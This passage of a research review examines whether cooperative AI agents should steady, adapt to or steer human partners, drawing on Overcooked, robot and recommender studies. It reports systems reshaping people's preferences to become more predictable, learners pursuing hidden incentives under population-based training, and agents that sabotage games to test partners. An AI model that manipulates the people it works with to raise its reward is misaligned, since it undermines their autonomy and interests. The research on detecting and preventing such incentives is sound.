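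The same thing happened when two robot arms played air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the agent had last blocked. LILI blocked 91 percent of the last 100 shots, compared with 44 percent for SAC. Blocks on the left earned a bonus, and LILI drew 41 percent of the shots there by getting the striker to alternate between left and middle. Its average reward was 1.15 per shot, compared with 1.0 for the version that didn't try to influence the striker.

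Xie and colleagues planned to test LILI with people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when human shots were imperfect. They instead tested the version without influence against an expert human, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots, while SAC blocked 18. This is evidence that predicting a person's behavior helps in a competitive game, but it comes from a single player and doesn't test whether settling that behavior helps.

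Steadying the speaker lowers the task reward at first, so LILI stops doing it, while SILI continues because it also receives a stability reward. In the speaker task and the unequal circle, agents could have earned more task reward by steadying the partner, but those trained on task reward alone didn't reliably learn to do so. Training on joint reward therefore doesn't always teach an agent to simplify its partner, even when doing so would increase that reward.

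### When steadying a partner costs nothing

Wang and colleagues state a condition under which steadying should not reduce the task reward in the long run. Let V*(z) be the most the agent can earn with a partner who keeps to strategy z. The agent must be able to hold the partner at a strategy that maximizes V*. In the kitchen, the agent can earn at most 10 points with a person who keeps to A and 6 with a person who keeps to B, so the condition holds only if the agent can hold the person at A.

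Steadying the partner can still raise the expected joint reward when the condition fails. For example, it does so if the person settles on B after choosing A less than 60 percent of the time. The unequal circle is a similar case. Its stable goal was farther from the agent's starting point, so it was worth less than the nearby goals would have been if they had stayed still.

The condition also leaves out the reward lost in keeping the partner steady. V*(z) is the reward the agent could get if the partner kept to z whatever the agent did. But in the speaker task the agent has to keep making its detour to hold the partner to z, and in a kitchen it might have to keep stepping aside. If this loses more reward than the partner's steadiness adds, the pair does better without that steadiness.

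In most of the seven tasks every strategy was equally good, so the condition was met as long as the agent could keep the partner on any one strategy. Wang and colleagues defend this choice of tasks by arguing that a partner with several equally good options is especially likely to switch between them. They call for more work on tasks where some strategies are better than others, in which a stability reward can do harm.

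In the kitchen example, suppose the agent can hold the person at B but not at A, and that a person left alone chooses A 80 percent of the time, independently in each game. The pair then averages 8 points without intervention, and the person's direction changes between consecutive games 32 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, the value Wang and colleagues used, the agent's average reward is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 0.32 = 3.84 if it leaves the person alone and 0.5 × 6 = 3 if it holds them at B, so it leaves them alone. If the designer had counted each point as a tenth, these rewards would be 0.24 and 0.30, and the agent would hold the person at B, lowering the pair's average score by a quarter. A safe value of β therefore depends on the scale of the task reward and on how much worse the stable strategy is.

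### What the theory of cooperation requires

Theoretical work on learning to cooperate seems at first to support this view. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, consider a learner, Alice, who plays the same game endlessly with an unknown partner, Bob. They measure Alice's regret, which is how much less she earns on average than if she had followed the best fixed strategy from the start, taking into account how Bob would have reacted to it.

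Some partners make regret unavoidable because they never forgive a mistake. Suppose a pair earns 2 points a game for taking the same route and 0 for taking different ones, and Bob also has a safe action that earns 1 point whatever Alice does. He accepts only one of the two routes, and if Alice ever takes the other, he plays safe forever. Alice can't find out which route he accepts without risking that mistake. The best she can do is guess, which earns an average of 1.5 points a game, while taking the right route from the start would have earned 2.

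Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem concerns partners who do forgive. Whatever has happened before, if Alice commits to an action for good, her average reward settles at a level that depends only on that action. Even so, no learning algorithm does well with all such partners. In a game with N actions, where the pair earns 1 point for matching and 0 otherwise, every algorithm has some forgiving partner against whom its regret is at least

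½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions this comes to almost 0.32 points out of a possible 1, and it approaches one half as N grows.

The proof shows that Alice can fail whether or not she stops exploring. If she eventually commits to one action, Bob can play at random until she has probably settled, and then match only an action she was unlikely to settle on. If she never stops exploring, Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with an action and start matching her only after that. For algorithms that might do either, the proof may need a Bob whose strategy no computer could carry out. It is an open question whether some algorithm could succeed with every forgiving partner that a computer could run.

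Ordinary learning rules can also make Alice wait a long time to find out what reward a change in her behavior would bring. In fictitious play, a classic example, Bob chooses the best response to the overall frequency of Alice's past actions. If two routes are equally good and Alice has taken the first one 100 times, she has to take the second 101 times before Bob follows. This wait grows with the number of rounds they have already played.

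These results support assuming some regularity in a partner, which is weaker than making the partner simple. Earlier algorithms can guarantee low regret if Alice can always discover how well an action works within a fixed time, whatever has happened before. A partner can meet this requirement while still responding to Alice and to the situation. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that Bob adapts only in ways that make sense given his beliefs about Alice. In one version, Bob himself chooses the least complex of the strategies he expects to work best.

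Settling a partner solves the problem when the agent can hold that partner at one strategy, because the partner is then certainly regular. But the theorem covers every learning algorithm in these games, including one that tries to settle Bob, so this approach will also fail with some partners.

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) makes the stronger assumptions that each partner's average payoff is close to what the best single action would have earned against the other player's actions, and that any two members of the population do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium. These assumptions still aren't enough for a newcomer to cooperate at first meeting, because the members may rely on a private convention, such as an opening sequence of moves that works like a handshake. The newcomer has to watch pairs of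 them play first.

In their solution, the agent first copies a member of the population for long enough to pass the handshake and reach a good way of playing. It then commits to a strategy of its own, chosen so that the partner's best response earns the partner about as much as before. The number of games the agent must watch depends on how long it imitates, not on how long the whole game lasts. But with two actions, each extra step of imitation multiplies the paper's bound on this number by more than four.

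In this scheme the agent keeps its behavior fixed, and its partner adapts. The partner may well settle as a result, as the volleyball player does when a teammate reliably steps back. But the players have separate payoffs, and the guarantee concerns the partner's payoff. A stability reward doesn't protect that payoff, because the reward is the same whichever behavior the partner settles into.

### People adapt back

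A method that steadies one partner may fail with another. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, point out that people respond to the same robot in different ways and one person's responses can change over time. Their agent trains with several simulated partners and infers from the last four games how the current partner is reacting. With a new partner, it keeps its learned behaviors and relearns only how the partner responds.

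In a test of RILI, 18 people built towers from four blocks. A robot arm pushed the blocks toward each person, some closer than others, and earned reward for each block that matched a target order, which the participants never learned. Within 35 rounds, RILI learned to arrange the blocks so that people built the right tower. SILI's reward kept fluctuating, and the difference in reward between the two methods was statistically significant in the last five rounds. SILI often left all four blocks at about the same distance, so people built towers roughly at random.

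RILI succeeded by relying on people's responsiveness, since they built different towers when the blocks arrived in a different arrangement. The robot needed people to respond in a consistent way, and the researchers helped by telling participants whether to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who are free to change how they respond.

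Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, studied people who were free to change their behavior. An autonomous car tried to make human drivers slow down, choosing its moves on the assumption that they would respond in their own best interest. Forty-five people took part online and ten drove a simulator, each for 36 rounds. Online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last round than in their first, except at roundabouts, where few had yielded at first. Simulator drivers also got significantly farther by the end. They had practiced to an expert level beforehand, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the whole change.

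The researchers then made a robot harder to predict. Eleven people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone whose goal was to go first. One version always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance, while the other switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. The predictable drone spent significantly more time backing up than the random one. It also backed up more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, so people may have been learning to exploit it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The driving study is therefore better evidence that people learn to resist a predictable robot.

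In both studies the robot and the person had competing aims. A driver who learned to anticipate the car used that knowledge to get past it. With a joint reward, someone who learns to anticipate the agent can use that knowledge to coordinate with it, so this objection is much weaker. It still applies if the person has private reasons to resist, such as disliking the role the agent leaves them.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* that erratic robots also lose people's trust. Their controller tracks a driver's strategy for the current encounter, which changes quickly, and the driver's belief about whether the robot is assertive or likely to give way, which changes more slowly. It is designed to keep the driver from concluding that the robot always yields, and it also penalizes erratic behavior. In repeated lane merges, it performed about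 as well as controllers that rely on unpredictability, and participants trusted it significantly more. This gives the settling view a more realistic goal, since an agent may be able to keep a person's expectations steady even when it can't fix their actions.

Another reply is to make relearning fast. *CooT* (2025) describes a test in Overcooked's Coordination Ring in which an agent played a few games with one simulated partner before the researchers swapped in another with different preferences. The agent needed 3.67 games on average, and never more than six, to score as well as it did when it had played with the new partner all along. That delay matters little if the partner changes every 40 games, but if the partner changes every four, the agent would hardly ever catch up, and the case for settling the partner remains strong.

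### Steering toward better teamwork

A more recent method influences teammates without rewarding steadiness. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, first train five teams of simulated cooks. Each agent earns extra reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully within the next four steps. Another bonus keeps the teams different from one another.

The researchers give each team m a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on how well it performs. A second network watches the latest 20 steps of play and estimates the probability p(m) that they came from each team. The quality of the current play is

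Q = Σ p(m) S(m)

A new agent then trains with members of these teams and earns a steering bonus whenever Q rises over the next ten steps. Suppose the current play is equally likely to have come from a team with a score of 0.4 or one with a score of 0.9, so Q is 0.65. If the probability of the better team rises to 80 percent, Q becomes 0.80 and the bonus is 0.15, which has half weight in the agent's training reward.

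A pair that settles into a poor pattern would earn the maximum stability reward under SILI, but it earns no steering bonus. However, the steering bonus does not penalize falls in Q, so an agent could in principle collect it repeatedly by letting the team's play get worse and then improve.

Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people in Overcooked. Ten played alone with the agent, and the other 20 formed pairs, each with the agent as a third cook. Everyone also played with MEP and GAMMA, two agents that had trained with deliberately varied partners. Each team size had three layouts, and the new agent scored significantly higher than both rivals in two of the six settings. In the two-player Pipeline layout, where ingredients pass along a chain, it averaged 251 points, compared with 217 for MEP and 174 for GAMMA. In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, it averaged 479, compared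 with 435 for MEP and 423 for GAMMA. It had no significant advantage in the other four settings.

Higher scores alone don't show that the agent changed how people played, because it may just have been better at its own part of the work. In questionnaires, people also reported trusting the machine teammates less than their human ones. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that if the simulated teams never discover the ways of cooperating that people would prefer, the agent can't steer toward them.

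## The view that an agent should adapt to a varied partner

If an agent adapts to its partner, its designers don't have to decide in advance how people ought to cook. Supporters of this approach can argue that much of the variation in people's behavior doesn't hurt the team, that some of it gives the agent information it would otherwise lack, and that training can prepare the agent for the rest. If they are right, an agent that simplifies its partner's behavior will often remove variation that is harmless or useful.

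### Variation that costs nothing

A driver needs to know which side of the road other cars will use, but not where each car is going. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, formalize this distinction by calling two partner policies strategically equivalent if they have the same set of best responses. An agent that knows which class of equivalent policies its partner's policy belongs to can choose its own policy without knowing anything more about the partner.

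They illustrate this with a small game in which the agent and its partner choose at the same time and receive the same score.

| | Partner chooses C | Partner chooses D | Partner chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's reward is the same whether its partner takes C or E. If the partner takes D with probability d, A earns 1 − d on average and B earns d. The partner's policies therefore fall into three classes. The best response is A when d is below one half and B when d is above it, and the two are equally good when d is one half.

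A partner who chooses C and E equally often has a variability of 1 bit, yet the agent can choose A and score 1 every time. A partner who chooses C 60 percent of the time and D 40 percent is slightly less variable, at 0.97 bits, but the agent averages only 0.6.

Variation can lower the joint reward even when partners are strategically equivalent. A is the best response to both of these partners, so they belong to the same class, even though the pair loses 0.4 points a game when the partner is the one who sometimes takes D. Lauffer and colleagues therefore define a stricter relation, which also requires the best responses to earn the same reward. As in the one-move kitchen game, the pair avoids losing reward to variation only when one action by the agent is a best response to everything the partner might do.

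Random behavior can also increase what an agent has to know. Suppose a pair scores 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. If the partner picks uniformly at random from a group of actions, the best responses are exactly the actions in that group, so each possible group forms its own class. With ten actions there are 1,023 classes, compared with ten if the partner always chooses the same action.

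### What two cooks need to know about each other

Lauffer and colleagues counted the classes in several small Overcooked kitchens, considering only deterministic policies. Their algorithm works backward from the last time step. At each point, it groups the partner's possible continuations by the agent's best action and the reward that follows, then uses these groups to analyze the previous step.

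| Kitchen | Time steps | What earns reward | Classes | What distinguishes the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 11 | An onion and a tomato in the same pot | 1 | Nothing |
| Schelling | 8 | Each onion in a pot | 2 | Which cook takes the central tile first |
| Cramped | 9 | Each onion in a pot | 2 | Which cook collects onions first |
| Locked In, cooks see each other | 7 | An onion exactly one step after a tomato | 2 | Which cook takes which ingredient |
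| Locked In, pot blocks the view | 7 | Same | 6 | Which cook takes which ingredient, and whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6 |

Coordination Ring has a single class even though the cooks can choose different ingredients, pots and ways around the counter. Each cook can see what the other is doing and respond, so neither needs to know anything about the other beforehand. This fits the finding by Gessler and colleagues that separately trained agents did much better together in the ring after practicing from more kitchen positions, without agreeing on a direction.

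In the Schelling kitchen, both cooks want the same central tile, and if they step toward it at the same time, neither moves. Once one occupies it, the other's best response is settled. In Locked In, cooks who can see each other wait until one commits to an ingredient. If the pot blocks their view, they must already agree on the ingredients and the timing. An agent guessing among six equally likely conventions would be right only one time in six, so a partner with a known habit would be very valuable.

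Shared codes have the same problem. In another of the paper's games, one player sees which of two symbols has come up and sends a 0 or a 1, and the other has to name the symbol. The signal alone doesn't tell the receiver what it means. Of the three classes in this game, two correspond to the two possible codes, and each earns the full point. In the third, the receiver ignores the signal and earns half a point on average.

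Lauffer and colleagues conclude that a cook in Overcooked needs prior knowledge of its partner only when the two must choose between good but incompatible plans at the same moment. They consider such moments rare, which would explain why agents trained without human data can cooperate fairly well with people. A partner's predictability therefore helps mainly when the two must choose between incompatible plans simultaneously, as in the one-move kitchen game, or without seeing each other.

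The evidence for this comes from games of 7 to 11 steps, while Carroll and colleagues scored their teams over 400 steps. The researchers found similar results with other lengths in Coordination Ring, but a long game gives the cooks more chances to reach for the same thing at once. The assumption of optimal play is a more serious limit. The counts include only partners whose play is a best response or part of an equilibrium, so the partner in the ring is also watching and stepping aside. The analysis doesn't cover a person who stops in the corridor or forgets the pot. The single class shows that two excellent cooks need no agreement in advance, but an agent working with an ordinary person may still need to learn that person's habits.

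### Variation that carries information

Some variation is worth keeping even if it makes the human harder to predict. Suppose again that each order calls for onion or tomato soup with equal probability and only the human can see the order slip. The pair scores 10 if both cook the right soup, 2 if both cook the wrong one, and 0 if they cook different soups.

If the human follows the slip and the agent can't watch, the agent has to guess. It matches the human half the time, so the pair averages 5 points. If the agent can watch the human choose first, it matches every time and the pair scores 10. If the human always cooks onion, the pair scores 10 points on onion orders and 2 on tomato orders, an average of 6, whether or not the agent can watch.

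| Human | Agent cannot watch | Agent can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the slip | 5 | 10 |
| Follows the slip 80 percent of the time | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Always cooks onion | 6 | 6 |

Simplifying the human who follows the slip raises the joint reward by 1 point if the agent can't watch and lowers it by 4 if it can. Maximizing the same joint reward can therefore favor either a simpler human or a more responsive one, depending on what the agent can see. If the agent can watch in a share w of the games, the pair earns 5 + 5w on average with the human who follows the slip. This exceeds the 6 points earned with the simplified human when the agent can watch in more than one game in five. If the agent has to wait in order to watch, the pair should still wait as long as the delay lowers the reward by less than 4 points.

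The gain from simplifying depends entirely on the 2 points the pair earns for a shared mistake. If wrong soups earned nothing, a pair whose human always cooked onion would average 5 points, and the habit would gain them nothing even when the agent couldn't watch the human.

The row for the careless human shows that chance and responsiveness affect the score differently. Removing the human's mistakes raises the score in both columns, from 4.2 to 5 and from 8.4 to 10, while removing the human's response to the order raises it only when the agent can't watch.

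### Training against many partners

An agent can prepare for partners it has never met by training with many different ones. If P(q) is how often partner q appears in training and S(π, q) is the score of an agent with policy π alongside that partner, the agent learns to maximize

J(π) = Σ P(q) S(π, q)

An agent trained to maximize its average reward across varied partners will hedge between them if it can't tell them apart. Suppose the one-move kitchen game repeats 20 times with the same partner, and that 40 percent of the training partners always go clockwise and the rest always go counterclockwise. An agent without memory does best by playing safe on every move, which earns 5 points a move. An agent with memory can play safe once, see which way its partner goes, and match that direction from then on. It averages 7.47 points a move, close to the 7.6 it would earn if it knew the direction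 from the start. Varied training therefore works best for an agent that can recognize what kind of partner it has.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced an early method of this kind, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). The researchers trained 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they might arrive at different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. The early versions stood in for less skilled people. The researchers then trained a new agent to be the best response to this whole collection, freezing the partners' policies so that only the new agent learned.

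Variation in the training partners' skill mattered a great deal. When paired with a program that imitated human players, FCP agents delivered an average of 10.6 soups a game, while agents trained only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. When paired with untrained partners, they averaged 8.6 and 1.0. Adding training partners with different kinds of neural networks brought no further improvement.

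More partners don't help if their differences are irrelevant. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of two teams that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. Members of the two teams could swap places without losing any reward, so an agent gains little by training with both. Their method, CoMeDi, looks for conventions that actually conflict. Each new convention trains to maximize

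self-play score − α · (cross-play score) + β · (mixed-play score)

The cross-play score is what the new convention earns with the most compatible of the earlier ones, and α and β are weights set by the designer. Without the mixed-play term, agents could learn to test each other, for example by leaving a plate in an odd place, and then sabotage the game if the partner didn't respond as expected. Two such conventions would look incompatible even if they divided the cooking in the same way. In mixed play, a game begins with moves from either self-play or cross-play and then switches to self-play without warning, so an agent that sabotages the game lowers its own score.

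Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players on a line try to land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. A player did this in 16 percent of cross-play games without mixed play and in none with it. But when they gave mixed play too much weight, the supposedly new convention followed the same path as the old one in 24 percent of games.

Systems from 2025 and 2026 put more effort into recognizing the partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, which learns to sort recorded play into types of partner and trains a response to each type. During a game, it gives every type a weight and compares that type's predictions with what the partner actually does. After each step, types that predicted well gain weight, and the agent then shares some of the weight equally:

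new weight = (1 − α) · (updated weight) + α/K

Here K is the number of types and α is the share of weight the algorithm redistributes. With α at 0.4 and 11 types, no type's weight can fall below 3.6 percent, so the agent can recover quickly if its partner switches to a type it had almost ruled out. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this redistribution did not detect the change and scored lower in the second half. The algorithm's mathematical guarantee limits errors in predicting the partner. Good predictions lead to good scores only if the agent has also learned good responses.

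*CooT* recognizes partners without sorting them into types. Its training data comes from 36 simulated cooks with hidden preferences, such as a strong dislike of picking up dishes, each playing with an agent trained as its best response. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, learns to use a record of recent games to predict what the best-response agent would do. The network stays the same when the partner is new, and only the record changes.

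*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. Its agent, CECP, also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner will do. In one position in Coordination Ring, one pot holds two onions and a nearer pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot, apparently counting on the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the farther pot, which needs only one more, so that at least one soup gets made.

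CECP's training partners were not especially varied by a standard measure of how differently agents act in the same position. In Coordination Ring they scored 0.245, while FCP's partners scored 0.384 and CoMeDi's 0.456, yet CECP did better with people there. This supports the argument by Sarkar and colleagues that differences in how partners act matter less than differences in what they require. However, CECP also had more varied kitchens and the prediction task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partner variety.

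Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, divide an agent called IAD into two levels. The upper level observes the partner and picks a skill, and the lower level carries it out. Extra reward makes the skills distinct, and each skill produces a consistent sequence of actions. The agent can adapt to its partner while keeping its own behavior orderly, for example by following a person clockwise or counterclockwise around the ring. Chirra and colleagues also list adaptation during play among the coordination mechanisms in policies that language models wrote as code.

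*PopGen* (2026) reports counts that show its agent adapting to different partners. When the partner only loaded and started the pot, the agent served 8.1 soups a game. When the partner only plated and served, the agent switched jobs and put 5.2 onions in the pot. An agent trained by self-play served 5.6 soups with the partner who loaded and started the pot, but did almost nothing with the one who plated and served. With a partner who loaded the pot but never started it, the self-play agent picked up dishes 22 times a game and served no soup. The adaptive agent served only 0.7 soups with that partner, so at best it adapted to the missing job some of the time.

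### Results with people

Researchers have tested several of these agents with human players. Scores in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies used different rules and game lengths.

| Agent | Study | People | Kitchens | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* | 114 | Five | Significantly higher than three rivals |
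| CoMeDi | Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | Coordination Ring | 3.68, against 2.48, 2.24 and 2.08 for other agents and 3.25 for an expert human partner |
| TALENTS | *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 119 | Three | Significantly higher than two rivals |
| CooT | *CooT* | 36 | Coordination Ring | 63.5, against 53.0, 51.0 and 40.5 |
| IAD | Ahmad and colleagues | 24 | Five | From 60 against 46 in Coordination Ring to 198 against 136 in Asymmetric Advantages; higher than its one rival in all five |
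| CECP | Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit | Significantly higher than five rivals |

Each study favors the agent its researchers built, but the results are consistent across six methods and almost 400 people. The result for CECP is especially strong because four of its five rivals had trained in the two kitchens used for the test, while CECP had seen neither. People also rated CECP more adaptive and less frustrating than its rivals. In the CooT study, half of the participants chose CooT as their favorite of four agents, although its score and the runner-up's have overlapping margins of error.

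Higher scores could also come from people adapting to the agent. In the CooT study, each person played eight rounds in a row with the same agent, which is enough time to learn its habits. The clearest evidence that these agents adjust comes from tests with simulated partners. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that in all five standard kitchens, CECP acted differently in the same position depending on its partner's skill.

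Tests with simulated partners can still fail to predict how well an agent will do with people. In Coordination Ring, an agent called HSP averaged 41.1 points with CooT's simulated test partners, slightly more than CooT's 38.3. With people, HSP scored 40.5 and CooT scored 63.5. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds limits on human perception and movement into simulated partners to make them more realistic. These partners behave similarly to real players but don't reproduce all the differences among those players, and the researchers haven't yet tested the trained agents with people.

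Even when most people favor the same convention, an agent has to handle their departures from it. Sarkar and colleagues matched 25 players' games to the eight conventions their method had found. Twenty players mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play produces, three mostly followed another, and two mostly followed a third, but nobody kept perfectly to one. Yet the agent trained only by self-play had the lowest score, 2.08.

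CECP's results also give some support to the view that predictability helps. The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. If so, skill may explain both the accuracy and the score, and making an unskilled player more predictable wouldn't necessarily raise the score.

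### What adapting leaves unsolved

Adapting takes time, and the agent earns less while it learns. With unfamiliar simulated partners, *CooT* reports improvement over about the first 15 games. Across five kitchens, its agent averaged 57 percent of the score that a best response to each partner would have earned, with a low of 30 percent in Counter Circuit and a high of 96 percent in an easier layout. Performance improved as the agent's memory grew to five games and then declined, which *CooT* attributes to outdated information about the partner. TALENTS avoids some of this delay by adjusting within a game, but no agent can learn from a partner's behavior before seeing any of it, so adaptation can't keep two strangers from reaching for the same tile on their first move.

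An agent also adapts well only to partners that resemble those in its training. In Forced Coordination, where each cook depends completely on the other, TALENTS averaged 34 points with simulated partners, compared with 56 for a plain best-response agent trained with the same population. The researchers attribute the lower score to training with many unskilled partners, which gave the agent little reward to learn from. A training population has to include weak partners to prepare an agent for beginners, but too many of them can stop it from learning the task.

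An agent trained with frozen partners can't change their policies, so it never earns reward for changing them, as it would under a stability reward. This suits a designer who doesn't want the agent to simplify people, but it also means the agent never learns to lead a partner to a better policy. If a training partner always goes counterclockwise, every attempt to go clockwise scores 0, so the agent learns to follow. If it then meets a person with the same habit who would gladly change direction, it will follow that person too, and the pair will keep scoring 6 points a move when it could score 10.

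## The view that the incentive works against the human

An agent that learns with real people can increase its reward by changing how they behave, which it can't do when it trains with partners whose behavior is fixed. Critics worry that training for high reward will therefore favor making people more predictable in ways they would object to, even if no designer intended it.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The systems that choose what people see on social media typically aim to maximize clicks. Russell argues that the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so such a system could push its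 users toward extremes.

Suppose a person wants music half the time and news the other half, and clicks only on items that match their mood, which the system can't see. Whatever the system shows, it gets a click half the time. If the person came to want music 90 percent of the time, the system could always show music and get a click 90 percent of the time. But if changing the person took 50 recommendations, during which they clicked only 30 percent of the time, the system would lose 10 clicks and then gain 0.4 clicks on each later recommendation. It would break even after 75 recommendations in total, so a system that maximizes only the next click would not try to change the person.

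*Performative Power* (2022) states the general point for a firm that predicts people's behavior. Let PR(θ) be the average loss of a predictor θ once people have reacted to it. The firm can fit its predictor to people as they are, which gives θ_SL, or choose the predictor with the lowest loss after people react, which gives θ_PO. Then

PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_SL)

because the second method allows the firm to steer people toward more predictable behavior. In the kitchen, an agent that only learns its best response earns V(p) with the person as they are. An agent that can also shift p at no cost can't do worse, since it can always leave the person alone. The inequality doesn't tell us how much steering gains. That depends on how far the firm can move people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, connect with power in digital markets.

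### Do recommenders make people predictable?

To confirm Russell's claim, researchers would have to show that recommenders change people's preferences, that the change makes people easier to predict, and that this added predictability is why the systems cause the change. A system might show extreme content because it gets clicks right away, and any gain in predictability would then be a side effect. Russell told the World Economic Forum (2022) that hundreds of nudges a day can greatly change people's beliefs and preferences, but the evidence for his full claim is incomplete.

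Some readers narrow their interests over time. *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) followed 1,037 recent users of a news service and measured how widely their reading spread across groups of articles. Average entropy fell from 0.718 in early June to 0.619 in mid-July. The study compares the same readers in two periods, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking system from other changes over those weeks.

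On Twitter, the variety of what users shared rose instead. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, followed 18,076 users who shared posts by members of Congress on 21 topics. Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, but the average entropy of a user's shares rose from 1.21 bits in 2014 to 1.89 in 2017 before leveling off. This doesn't show that the algorithm had no narrowing effect, because average shares per user also rose, from 13 in 2014 to 43 in 2018, and someone who shares more posts will usually cover more topics. In the researchers' simulations, variety was highest when the algorithm chose about 12 percent of the feed, and fell below the level of a feed without an algorithm once it chose more than about 35 percent.

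Other simulations also give mixed results. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each person's consumption on the music service Last.fm became much more varied as people relied more on recommendations, whichever recommender they used. On Amazon, the effects were small and differed between recommenders.

The best evidence that a feed can change people comes from an experiment on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved toward more conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of questions about policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently in part because people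 kept following the activist accounts they had found through it. This may explain why an earlier study that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

The algorithm on X had no significant effect on partisanship or on how people felt about the opposing party, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that feeds drive people to extremes. It also didn't measure how predictable people became. A laboratory experiment described in PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* comes closer to that question. Participants learned to sort imaginary aliens into groups, and those who learned through a personalized algorithm sampled a narrower range of information and later made more errors than a control group. However, the algorithm itself limited what they saw, so their narrower sampling may not reflect a change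 in what they wanted. Feeds can evidently have lasting effects on people, but Russell's explanation of why remains unproven.

### When a learner acts on the incentive

A learning system can have an incentive without acting on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the difference between having an incentive and acting on it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Distributional shift is a change over time in the data a system encounters, and it is auto-induced if the system's own behavior causes it. For example, a recommender can improve its accuracy by changing what its users like or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad. A good collision alarm also changes its own data, because drivers brake and avoid the predicted crash.

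Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would raise the learner's score. They call the incentive revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

Their first test is structured much like simplifying a partner. At each step, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. By guessing that high, the learner accepts a larger error now to make the next step easier.

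In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The agent is told to maximize only its current reward, so it passes the test if it defects. If it cooperates, it has found the long-term benefit that its designers tried to hide.

Standard learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations, learners often failed, even though each one still learned only from immediate results. Selection favored learners whose earlier behavior had made their later steps easier.

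Even without selection, Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore overestimated the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner benefits from what the first one did. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. But with ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

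Context swapping was ineffective in a simulated news service. Showing simulated users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and they used the service more if they liked what it showed them first. Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy made predictions improve sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive. Because the simulation included this drift by design, the result shows that a training method can increase it, but not that real users' interests drift this way.

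Whether a cooperative agent learns to reshape people's habits depends largely on whether training counts one game or many. If the agent gets credit only for the current game and people change their habits between games, the incentive to reshape them is present but hidden. The incentive can still appear within a game, since 400 steps of Overcooked give a person time to learn to step aside. An agent that maximizes its score over many games with the same partner can learn to influence that partner from one game to the next. LILI, the method that Xie and colleagues trained this way, learned to influence its moving target but didn't reliably learn to steady the speaker, so an agent may fail to pursue an incentive even when its training counts many games.

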